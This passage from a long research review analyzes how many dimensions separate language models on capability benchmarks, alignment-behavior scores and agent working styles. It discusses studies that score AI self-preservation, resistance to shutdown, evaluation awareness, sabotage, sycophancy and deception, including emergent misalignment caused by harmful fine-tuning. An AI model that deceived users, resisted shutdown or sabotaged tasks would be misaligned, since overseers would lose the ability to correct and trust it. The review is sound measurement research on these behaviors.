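A second component was borderline when compared with random data. Models scored high on it if they did well at office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and low if they did well at video understanding, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

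Two 2026 analyses used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers in the same way. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance, with a loading above 0.76 on every test. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use measure something distinct from academic tests. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before analyzing scores from July 6, 2026. Parallel analysis kept only one factor for the whole collection, so the four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

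| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then tests of fit | 1 general and 1 narrower |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components covering 97% of the variance | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalues above 1 and 85% of the variance | 8 |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | Parallel analysis | 1 and a borderline second |
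| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | Eigenvalues above 1 | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

### Comparing the results

The percentages in these studies are not directly comparable, because some are shares of all the variance and others are shares of the variance that tests have in common. In Zhu's data, the first principal component explains 79.4% of all the variance, while the leading factor in a three-factor analysis explains 74.5% of the common variance. If the analysis had only one factor, that factor would explain 100% of the common variance by definition.

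The participation ratio gives a fairer comparison. It is 1.7 for the correlations that Ilić and Gignac published and about 1.6 for Zhu's eigenvalues. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component explains 90% of the variance and the second 7%, so the ratio is about 1.2. The 27 tasks in Burnell and colleagues' study have an average correlation of 0.56, so even there the ratio can't be much above 3. The studies therefore agree more closely about how concentrated the variance is than about how many factors to keep.

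The choice of tests also affects how many dimensions an analysis finds. Epoch AI's leading component may be weaker than those in the other analyses because its tests were more varied. Zhu left the only test involving images out of the main analysis because too few models had a score on it. Unusual tests often have the most missing scores, so an analyst who requires good coverage may remove the tests that would reveal another dimension.

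Analyzing answers to individual questions can reveal differences between models that benchmark averages hide. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) applies a latent factor model to pass/fail answers from six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard and interprets three factors as quantitative reasoning, everyday common sense and resistance to misconceptions. Each factor is most strongly linked to questions from a different benchmark. Questions from the same benchmark share a format as well as a subject, so the factors could reflect either.

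### Missing scores

Few tables of public scores are complete, and how researchers handle the gaps can change the number of dimensions they find. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8, but a random half of the models have no score on the second. An analyst could fill each gap with the score predicted from the first test, or with the average score on the second.

| Treatment | Correlation | Participation ratio |
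|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| Fill gaps with predicted scores | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Fill gaps with the average score | 0.57 | 1.52 |

Predicted scores lower the number of dimensions because they fall exactly on the line that links the two tests, while real scores scatter around it. Using average scores raises the number because they do not reflect that link.

Ruan and colleagues filled in missing scores with predictions from the principal components, which favors finding fewer dimensions. Less than 1% of the scores were missing, so the effect was probably tiny.

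Epoch AI filled in each missing score with a weighted average of the five most similar models' scores. If those models are close matches, this works like a prediction and lowers the dimension count. If few models have taken a test, the five may not be very similar, and the filled-in score will be closer to the overall average. The method could also strengthen the Claude component. The models most similar to one version of Claude are likely to be other versions, so a strength that a few of them share may spread to those with missing scores. To measure these effects, Epoch AI could hide some known scores, fill them in the same way, and see how much the spectrum changes.

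Other researchers removed models or tests instead. Burnell and colleagues dropped tasks that many models had not taken and kept only models missing fewer than three scores. Kearns dropped 181 of 4,576 models and found no link between missing results and model size, release date or overall performance. Only 96 of Zhu's 421 entries had all 12 scores, and Zhu limits the conclusions to those 96. Removing models avoids having to estimate missing scores, but the models that remain may not be typical. If they're all strong, for example, they'll differ less in general ability, and smaller dimensions will look more important.

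The model in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* is designed for tables with gaps, so the analyst doesn't have to fill them in first. Such a model still needs assumptions about why the answers are missing, and the gaps in public benchmark tables are unlikely to be random.

### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which a single dimension would dominate the scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of this work, and the scores rise together.

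Unrelated abilities can produce a large first component if developers improve them all together. Suppose there are 12 such abilities and one test for each. Developers with more money and newer methods improve all 12, and this accounts for 80% of the variance between models on each test. The other 20% is specific to the ability. Every pair of tests then correlates at 0.8, and the first component explains 82% of the variance, close to the 79% that Zhu found.

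Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming work over many steps, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The evidence is weak because the component was only borderline. Epoch AI finds stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on specialized training data, though such training might also improve other abilities.

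The answer would affect forecasts. In a deep world, progress on one kind of task should bring progress on tasks that nobody trained for. In a contingent world, models could still improve on all kinds of tasks, but only while developers kept paying for each improvement.

### Thomson's argument

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many independent causes can produce a single factor. Suppose that models vary in 1,000 tiny, unrelated abilities and that each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 250 of their 500 abilities, so they correlate at about 0.5.

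Ten such tests would produce almost the same correlations as ten tests of one ability, each with a loading of 0.71. Factor analysis would find one factor in both cases, even though in the first case only about one of the 1,000 tiny abilities would affect all ten tests. The factor would measure how many of the abilities each model had overall.

In general, a test that uses a share *p* of the abilities has a loading of √*p*. A test that uses 81% of them has a loading of 0.9, and one that uses 9% has a loading of 0.3. On this account, a high loading shows that a test is broad, not that it is a pure measure of intelligence.

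In Thomson's example, the tests correlate because they draw on some of the same abilities, even though the abilities themselves are uncorrelated. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are correlated because developers improve them together, so tests can correlate even if each measures a completely different ability.

Overlap alone is unlikely to explain the results for language models. Zhu's tests correlate at 0.79 on average, so if overlap were the only cause, each test would have to use nearly 80% of all the abilities. That seems too high for tests as different as graduate-level science questions and simulated banking tasks. More plausibly, the tests overlap to some degree and developers also improve many abilities at once.

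### Model size

The leading dimension could partly reflect model size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its score on the general factor. Scores rose most steeply up to about 10 billion parameters. Burnell and colleagues found that size correlated more strongly with comprehension (0.70) than with reasoning (0.51) or text prediction (0.49).

Kearns developed the structured capabilities model to separate size from ability. It has three parts:

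1. Each model has several capabilities. Each capability depends on the logarithm of the model's size, plus a remainder that size doesn't explain.
2. Each task score depends on the capabilities, plus an error specific to that task.
3. The scores are on a transformed scale that allows for guessing and gives a curved relationship between capability and accuracy. For a task with chance accuracy *c*, a score *s* becomes the logarithm of (*s* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *s*), apart from constants that only shift and stretch the scale.

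Kearns fitted this model to scores on 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and compared it with an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores. Both used five factors. In the ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the ordinary analysis was a stand-in for size.

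Another of Kearns's results weakens that conclusion. In a version that used the transformed scores but left out size, the three leading factors had 41%, 37% and 14% of the common variance, almost the same as in the full model. The change of scale, rather than the addition of size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size also explains only part of the overlap between tasks. After Kearns removed its effect from each task, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

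In a second experiment, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then learned how the capabilities related to the missing task from the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, and used that relationship to predict the scores of the top 20%. Kearns compared these predictions with those from Ruan and colleagues' method, which is based on principal components, and from a formula based on model size alone.

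| Method | Average squared error for the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model had a lower error than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). A more sensitive test, which pairs the two errors for each task, gives a p-value of about 0.18, also not significant. One task, about working out when events happened, accounts for about 70% of the gap between the averages. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99. The experiment is good evidence that past scores predict new ones better than size does, but little evidence that the structured model is better than principal components.

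### Release date

Many companies no longer publish the size of their models, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on the leading factor. Zhu then removed the effect of date from every test and repeated the analysis. The leading factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this change was wide, from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5. Parallel analysis still kept one factor, so models released at about the same time still differ on a general factor.

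A model's age and size help predict where it falls on the leading dimension, with newer and larger models tending to score higher. This pattern is compatible with both the deep and the contingent explanations. A larger model could have more of one general ability, or it could have learned more separate skills from the same varied training text.

### What evidence would separate the explanations?

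Epoch AI suggests finding a test of something unusual that models have not seen in training and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. A strong correlation would favor the deep world. Outsiders can't easily identify such a test because they don't know what the training data contain. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so a collection of well-known unusual tests would be biased toward weak correlations.

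Haznitrama and colleagues provide some early evidence of this kind. They adapted three tests that psychologists use to study specific mental functions in people: completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But the picture version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09 with that average.

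With so few models, a true correlation of 0.6 could still produce a result as low as 0.09. The models also did worse with pictures than with text on all three tests, so some may have misread the images rather than failed to reason about them.

Narrow tests can also help check Thomson's explanation. If tests correlate because they use overlapping sets of small abilities, the correlations should shrink as the tests become narrower, but if all the tests measure one ability, the correlations should remain high after correcting for measurement error. In Kearns's data, two tasks that involve recalling details from a list correlated at 0.93, while judging statements about sports and working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11. This fits Thomson's account better, but both of the weakly correlated tasks offer only two answers, so guessing may have hidden a stronger link.

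If one ability and random noise explained all the differences in scores, a model's average score would predict its result on another benchmark as well as a more detailed summary would. Zhu tested this by leaving out each of the four professional benchmarks in turn and predicting it from the other 11. The average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was similar for the eight other benchmarks.

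The improvement appeared with linear prediction methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. It is consistent with parallel analysis finding a single factor, because parallel analysis tends to miss weak factors when one factor is strong. A strict version of the deep world, where models differ in only one ability, therefore looks unlikely, though the other abilities add little to the predictions.

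The best evidence would come from deliberately changing models instead of comparing the ones companies release. Ruan and colleagues come close to this by comparing models within families, where developers increase the computation used in training but keep the method roughly the same. In all 12 families they plotted, the leading component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computation, so a single change can improve many abilities at once. But the extra computation went into training on text about many subjects, which would have improved many abilities even if they were separate.

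A more decisive experiment would be to give copies of one model extra training, each in a different subject, and then test every copy on all the subjects. In a deep world, training in chemistry would also improve programming and legal reasoning, while in a contingent world it would mostly improve chemistry.

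## How many dimensions separate models in how they behave?

Models differ mainly along one dimension when researchers score them for good and bad conduct, but along several when researchers describe their working style or self-image. Four studies from 2026 cover both kinds of measurement and find between one and 19 dimensions.

Petrova and Burden scored 24 models on alignment behaviors such as honesty and acceptance of correction. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models harmful extra training and measured how much eight kinds of misbehavior increased. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied agent logs, which record each step a model takes when it uses tools to complete a task. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked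 models how strongly they agreed with statements about their own habits.

| Study | Models | Measurements | Method | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | Scores on 37 alignment behaviors | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Domingues and colleagues | 8, each retrained on 13 datasets | Changes in 8 misaligned behaviors | Participation ratio | 1.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 80 | 79 features of agent logs | Parallel analysis, separately for actions and language | 2 and 4 |
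| Contreras | 25 | Answers to 240 questionnaire items | Parallel analysis, then a comparison of smaller solutions | 19, of which 5 kept |

### A general alignment factor

In Petrova and Burden's scenarios, behaving well has a downside. One simulated user wants help with an investor pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model points out the problem, the user cites past success at raising money and asks again. A judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined these scores into one number per model for each of the 37 behaviors.

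The average correlation between two behaviors was 0.54, and 95.3% of the correlations were positive. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance (an eigenvalue of 22.28 out of a total of 37), and the second explained 7.8%. Parallel analysis kept only the first component, which Petrova and Burden call a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in intelligence testing.

These figures allow us to work out the participation ratio to within a narrow range. The first two components contribute 0.3624 and 0.0061 to the sum of squared shares, whose inverse is the ratio. The remaining 32% of the variance lies in components no larger than the second:

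- If the remainder is as concentrated as possible, it forms four components of 7.8% and one of 0.8%. Their squares add 0.0244, and the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.3929, or 2.5.
- If the remainder is as even as possible, it spreads over 21 components, because a table of 24 models has at most 23 in all. The squares add 0.0049, and the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.3734, or 2.7.

The small sample can't explain such a low value, because unrelated behaviors in a table of this shape would give a ratio of about 15. Chun and colleagues' correction for the sampling of models raises the ratio only slightly, to between 2.8 and 3.0. That correction assumes the 24 models are independent, but they come from nine providers. If they carried only as much information as nine independent models, the corrected ratio would be between 3.5 and 3.8.

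It is much less clear whether there is a second dimension. The second eigenvalue, about 2.9, is too small to pass standard parallel analysis, but that test can miss weaker factors when one factor dominates. If a single factor with the published loadings explained everything the behaviors share, chance would still produce a second eigenvalue of about 2.6 with 24 models, by a rough calculation. The real value is slightly higher, so the evidence for a second factor is borderline. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found at least two factors in safety benchmarks in a study of 134 models.

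Petrova and Burden also cite a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978. Alpha measures how consistently a set of measurements rises and falls together. With 37 behaviors, an average correlation of 0.54 is enough to produce that value, so alpha adds no information beyond the correlations. Alpha can also be high when there is more than one factor. Two unrelated groups of 18 and 19 behaviors, with correlations of 0.9 inside each group, would have an alpha of 0.97.

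### Alignment or capability?

More capable models tend to score higher on the general alignment factor. For the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the correlation was 0.72. Capability would then account for about 52% of the variance in factor scores. With so few models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so the true share could be from 16% to 78%.

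If capability affects the behaviors only through the first component, we estimate that removing capability would cut that component's share of the variance from 60% to about 42%. The dimension count, measured by the participation ratio, would rise to between 4 and 5. Alignment would look less unified among equally capable models, but one component would still be by far the largest.

The correlation doesn't show why the two go together. Some scenarios require skill as well as good intentions. In one, a user starts with questions about password safety and gradually moves toward breaking into someone else's account, and a weak model may miss the pattern. Companies with more money may also spend more on both capability and alignment. Petrova and Burden found that closed models outscored open ones by 0.65 points on average. They acknowledge that the factor could arise because developers apply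 similar training across many behaviors.

The slightly negative loading of self-preservation (−0.113) doesn't support a conclusion in either direction, because with 24 models the 95% interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30. Petrova and Burden interpret it as a sign that models with better general alignment are less inclined to preserve themselves. Their scoring guide suggests the opposite, since a model gets 5 points for supporting a kill switch and 1 for arguing against it. A negative loading would then mean that models with better scores elsewhere were slightly worse at accepting shutdown.

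Other loadings are low simply because the models scored alike. Evaluation awareness, which covers how a model acts when it knows it is being tested, had a loading of only 0.365. Every model scored between 4.40 and 5.00 on it, so there was little variation for the general factor to explain.

### Equal totals, different profiles

Domingues and colleagues also found one dominant dimension when they studied emergent misalignment, in which extra training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving violent advice. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 of these narrow datasets, producing 104 retrained models, and tested them on the EMERGE benchmark.

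EMERGE has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviors: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, false statements of fact, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behavior, the researchers excluded items on the subject of the extra training. They then measured the increase in misbehavior as a share of the room left for it to increase:

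change = (new rate − old rate) ÷ (1 − old rate)

If a model's rate of deception rises from 20% to 60%, the change is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5.

Before estimating the dimension, the researchers subtracted the average change for each dataset. This removed differences between datasets, so the result reflects differences in how the eight original models responded to the same training. The participation ratio was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when they shuffled the behavior labels. The first component explained 77.5% of the variance, with positive weights on all eight behaviors. Using the plain difference between the two rates gave almost the same ratio, 1.67.

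The 104 rows come from only eight original models, so they contain less independent evidence than their number suggests. Ministral-3-14B changed by 0.565 on average, nearly twice as much as the model with the next-largest change, while Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. A single extreme model can make behaviors look closely linked. Averaged over the datasets, the changes in sycophancy and in dangerous content correlate at 0.89 across the eight models, but at only 0.58 without Ministral-3-14B. That model also lost nearly seven percentage points on capability tests, so part of its change may reflect lost ability.

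Even when the dimension is low, a single overall rate of misbehavior can miss differences between models. Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with one such rate, based on eight open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues found that this rate tracks the average change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but leaves 40.5% of the variance in the eight-behavior profiles unexplained. Among 1,317 pairs of retrained models with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behavior was typically 0.28. Testing the same model on different samples of items typically gave a largest difference of 0.07.

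The single rate can miss changes in specific behaviors. Averaged over the eight models, the rate was 0.00 after training on insecure code, yet discrimination changed by 0.18. After training on wrong mathematics, the rate was again 0.00, but deception changed by 0.31.

These results are compatible with a participation ratio of 1.63. The first component leaves 22.5% of the variance in an average behavior unexplained, so the unexplained part has a standard deviation √0.225 ≈ 0.47 times the behavior's own. Two retrained models with the same score on the first component would therefore typically differ by 0.47 × √2 ≈ 0.67 standard deviations on each behavior. Across eight behaviors, the largest gap would usually exceed one standard deviation.

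The comparison of pairs also includes models trained on different datasets. The researchers subtracted each dataset's average before calculating the ratio, which removed the average differences between datasets. Datasets differ in which behaviors they affect most, so the ratio of 1.63 does not measure how many kinds of misalignment different training data can produce.

### Working styles in agent logs

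Alignment scores rate every behavior from bad to good, which makes an analysis more likely to find a single dimension. Zhao and colleagues instead looked for stable habits, whether good or bad. They collected 345,667 agent logs from 21 public benchmarks and analyzed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 12 types of task. The models ran in 50 harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and pass information back to it.

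They described each log with 318 features. Of these, 211 are functional, meaning they describe actions. The model GPT-OSS-120B labeled the actions in every step as planning, reasoning, executing and so on, and these features record how often each kind of action occurs, which kinds occur together, which follow which, and whether they come early or late. The other 107 features are linguistic and mostly give the percentage of words in categories such as pronouns, negations or polite expressions.

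Tasks and harnesses affect these features too. A model may write "please" more often in customer service than in programming, for example. The researchers estimated the average effect of each task and harness on each feature and subtracted it. They then kept only features that passed three tests:

| Test | What it checks | Minimum | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Two random halves of the logs for the same model and task give similar averages | 0.7 | 179 |
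| Consistency | Differences between models are similar from one type of task to another | 0.3 | 118 |
| Discriminability | Enough of the variance lies between models rather than between logs of one model | 0.10 | 79 |

The stability test is a correlation between the two halves, adjusted upward because each half contains only half the data. If the halves correlate at *r*, the adjusted value is 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*), so a correlation of 0.54 is just enough to pass. The consistency test averages the correlations between pairs of task types. Zhao and colleagues set its minimum at 0.3 because correlations between human behavior in different situations rarely exceed that.

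The third minimum is low, since a feature could pass even if 90% of its remaining variance lay between different logs of the same model. Even the most distinctive feature, use of the word "we", reached only 0.49. About half of its variance was therefore within models, so a single log is weak evidence of a model's habits.

For each model, the researchers averaged the 79 remaining features over its logs. They ran one factor analysis on the 31 functional features and another on the 48 linguistic ones. Using parallel analysis, they kept two functional factors, which explained 78% of the variance in the functional features, and four linguistic factors, which explained 71% of the variance in the linguistic features.

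| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Share of variance in its group | Average match with one task type left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next step almost every time | 43% | 0.99 |
| Deliberate | Analyzes what it has just seen before acting | 35% | 0.99 |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | 28% | 0.97 |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | 19% | 0.97 |
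| Energetic | Narrates its own checks in a positive tone | 17% | 0.93 |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words such as "always" | 7% | 0.91 |

The names can be misleading. "Responsible" describes a way of addressing the reader, not responsible behavior. "Talkative" describes sentence form, so a model can score high on it and still write little.

The last column comes from a check on whether the factors depend on any one type of task. The researchers removed each of the 12 types in turn and repeated the whole analysis, including the three tests. They compared the new factors with the original ones using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 if two sets of loadings have the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, the congruence between the loadings (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.9, 0.2) is 0.99. Researchers usually treat two factors as the same if the value is at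 least 0.95.

Both functional factors reappeared in all 12 repetitions, with a congruence of at least 0.97. The number of linguistic factors was less stable, staying at four in only six repetitions and otherwise ranging from three to six. The absolutist factor was the weakest. Its congruence fell to 0.61 without software engineering tasks and 0.76 without science tasks, and no factor matched it when the researchers left out dialogue. The two functional factors and the other three linguistic factors therefore have good support, but the absolutist factor is doubtful. The check varies the tasks but not the models, so it can't show whether another group of models would produce the same factors.

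Newer models scored higher on the planfulness factor (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and lower on the responsible (−0.68) and energetic (−0.53) factors. Only planfulness correlated with greater task success (0.38). Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agent work has encouraged explicit plans and a terser style, though they can't separate this effect from other changes between model generations with their data.

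### Nineteen factors or five?

Contreras wrote 240 statements about habits that researchers have documented in language models, such as giving unrequested background or declining requests that others might accept. In each of 30 rounds, 25 models rated their agreement with every statement from 1 to 5. The factor analysis used the first 15 rounds, which gave a table of 375 rows and 240 columns.

Parallel analysis found 19 factors. Contreras considered this too many and attributed most of them to small effects of the method. After comparing solutions with five to nine factors, Contreras kept five because that version fit best, replicated best and was easiest to interpret:

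- Responsiveness covers adapting to the user and engaging warmly.
- Deference covers staying within the request and withholding judgment.
- Guardedness covers caution and refusal.
- Boldness covers originality and confident opinions.
- Verbosity covers disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

The figure of 19 is hard to trust because differences between 25 models can fill at most 24 directions. If all 240 statements were unrelated but each model answered consistently, the table would have 24 large eigenvalues, averaging 10. If parallel analysis treats the 375 rows as independent, the largest eigenvalue expected by chance is only about 3.2. Parallel analysis would then keep nearly all 24 directions, even though the statements were unrelated.

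The five factors may also partly reflect this particular group of models. They explain 31.2% of the variance, but in the same example of unrelated statements and perfectly consistent models, the five largest components would explain about 30% by chance. Real answers vary from round to round, which lowers the chance figure, so the five factors probably do exceed it, but the percentage alone is still weak evidence for them.

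Contreras relied mainly on replication. The last 15 rounds gave nearly the same factors, with congruence of at least 0.957, but they used the same 25 models, so an accidental pattern in those models would have reappeared too. In a more informative test, which removed one developer's models at a time, most factors remained, but congruence for verbosity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. With so few models, the analysis is better evidence that five factors conveniently summarize these answers than that there are exactly five traits.

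### Self-report and behavior

A questionnaire can have a stable structure and still be a poor guide to what models do, so Contreras also gave the same models 20 ordinary requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 responses. One prompt asked for restaurant recommendations in a way that invited strong opinions without requiring them. Three judge models rated every response on the five factors, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

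| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judge models | Human ratings and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judge models largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves bore little relation to either set of ratings. The 95% interval for the average correlation between self-report and human ratings ran from −0.07 to 0.18. Guardedness shows the mismatch most clearly, because the human ratings for it were the most reliable. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

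Unreliable ratings explain little of the gap. Correcting for measurement error left four of the five correlations between −0.18 and 0.26. The fifth, for verbosity, rose from 0.40 to 0.71, but this exception is uncertain because the interval before correction ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap without designing any requests of their own. They compared their six factors with models' answers to a human questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. The average absolute correlation was 0.11. Extraversion should go with the energetic factor, but the correlation was 0.07. Conscientiousness correlated at 0.12 with planfulness, and agreeableness correlated at 0.20 with the responsible factor, but in the wrong direction.

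Zhao and colleagues give about 0.30 as the usual correlation between self-reported traits and matching behavior in people. Their p-values imply a sample of about 65 models, for which a correlation of 0.07 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.18 to 0.31. That interval includes 0.30, so one pair of traits can't rule out a link as strong as the one in people. The evidence for a real gap comes from the other weak pairs and from Contreras's results. Contreras used statements written for language models, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to human personality traits that don't suit models.

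Part of the gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave may come from the test formats. Contreras also wrote questions in which models chose among four responses to a scenario. These were meant to measure the same habits as the self-description statements, but the two formats ranked models in unrelated ways, with an average correlation of −0.07. Either way, the five questionnaire factors describe how models differ in their self-descriptions, and researchers can't use them to count the ways models differ in behavior.

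### How judges affect the count

A judge can lower the number of dimensions by letting a general impression influence every score. If it prefers the tone of one company's models, their scores on honesty, privacy and corrigibility (acceptance of human correction) will rise together, which strengthens the first component.

Petrova and Burden used Claude Opus 4.5 as their judge and tested it against people on 50 scenarios. The judge's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.84, but the overlap in the specific faults they identified was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge may therefore be good at telling better responses from worse ones but less good at distinguishing kinds of failure, and a count of dimensions depends on distinguishing them.

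They also compared Claude with judges from OpenAI and Google. After adjusting for how generously each judge scored, Claude favored Claude models by only 0.01 points. This is good evidence against simple favoritism, but judges from different companies could still share a preference. Contreras found a hint of this on responsiveness, where self-report correlated at 0.53 with the judge models and at only 0.18 with people. The difference had a p-value of 0.042 and wouldn't survive a correction for testing five factors.

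Judging errors can also raise the number of dimensions. In Domingues and colleagues' data, deception dominates the second component, and help with weapons of mass destruction dominates the third. The two judge models agreed least with a human annotator on these behaviors. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.44 and 0.36 for deception and both scored 0.30 for weapons, compared with an average of about 0.60 over all eight behaviors. The small extra dimensions could therefore be partly judging error, although this check used only about 22 responses per behavior.

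GPT-OSS-120B did a similar job on the agent logs, where it labeled actions. On a sample of 56 steps, its agreement with a human annotator was 0.30 on the same scale. It found planning in 22 steps, and the human found it in 11. If the labeler mistakes a certain way of writing for planning, it will do so in every task, and the resulting feature can pass all three of Zhao and colleagues' tests, which check whether a feature is a stable difference between models but not whether its label is right.

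### How selection and separate analyses affect the count

The choice of measurements can create a factor. Petrova and Burden's list includes both "privacy" and "privacy protection", and both "long-horizon sabotage" and "long-horizon sabotage resistance". Near-duplicates like these correlate strongly and increase the variance that the first component explains.

The overlap is greater among the functional features in the agent logs, where 20 of the 31 involve planning or reasoning. If a model plans in 60% of its steps, whatever it did in the step before, the features for planning after evaluation, after reflection and after a decision will all equal about 0.6. A planning factor would therefore appear even if models differed only in how often they plan. The overlap also helps the factor reappear when researchers leave out a task.

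Selection can also remove dimensions. Zhao and colleagues' consistency test discarded 61 features that were stable within a task but didn't separate models in the same way across tasks. The test suits a search for broad traits but leaves out differences that depend on the situation. For example, if some models are cautious only when handling money and others only when deleting files, the test would probably exclude those differences even though they are real.

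The two functional factors and the four linguistic ones make six named traits, but these may not be six independent dimensions. Zhao and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately, so a factor in one group could overlap with a factor in the other. In their published scores for 78 models, the deliberate and talkative factors correlate at about 0.6, and the planful and responsible factors at about −0.5.

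Much of the first overlap comes from six older models (three versions of Llama 3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen2.5-72B) that score high on both factors. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.3. Release date explains part of the second overlap, since newer models tend to be more planful and to score lower on the responsible factor. A joint analysis of all 79 features could therefore find fewer than six dimensions, and the number might change if the older models were left out.

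## How many dimensions does one model's behavior span?

The number depends on how researchers record the behavior. When they average a model's internal states over all its responses in a role, relatively few directions account for most of the variance between roles. When they record the probabilities the model gives to possible continuations of a text, the variation has a few strong directions and a very long tail of weak ones, so estimators give very different counts.

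### The limit set by the output layer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

The last stage of this calculation, the output layer, limits how freely the scores can vary. The model first condenses the preceding text into D numbers, where D is the model's width. Every token has its own fixed list of D weights, and its score is the sum of the D numbers multiplied by those weights. For many texts at once, this gives:

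L = HWᵀ

H has a row of D numbers for each text, W has a row of D weights for each token, and L is the table of scores. The rank of L can't exceed D, however many texts the table covers. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), for example, a model with 2.8 billion parameters has a width (D) of 2,560, so its next-token scores for a million texts would span at most 2,560 dimensions.

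Vocabularies are usually much larger than this, so the limit rules out most conceivable tables of scores. However, *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a width of two is enough for a model to give the most likely next token its correct probability, to any desired precision. Two dimensions can also be enough to select any token, for example if the tokens' weights are evenly spaced points on a circle. When the model's two numbers form an arrow pointing at one of these points, that token gets the highest score, and a longer arrow brings its probability closer to 1. Such a model could write any text even though its table of scores has a rank of two, so the rank doesn't measure how many different things a model can write.

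Models learn faster with a less restrictive output layer. Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of this layer, from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model needed 700 million tokens of training to match what the lowest-rank model achieved after 11 billion. Godey and Artzi attribute this mainly to the layer's effect on training. The training signal that corrects the model's predictions has to pass back through the output layer, and in the existing models they examined, 95–99% of the signal's size was lost there. The experiment therefore doesn't show that good predictions need thousands of directions.

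### A table of longer continuations

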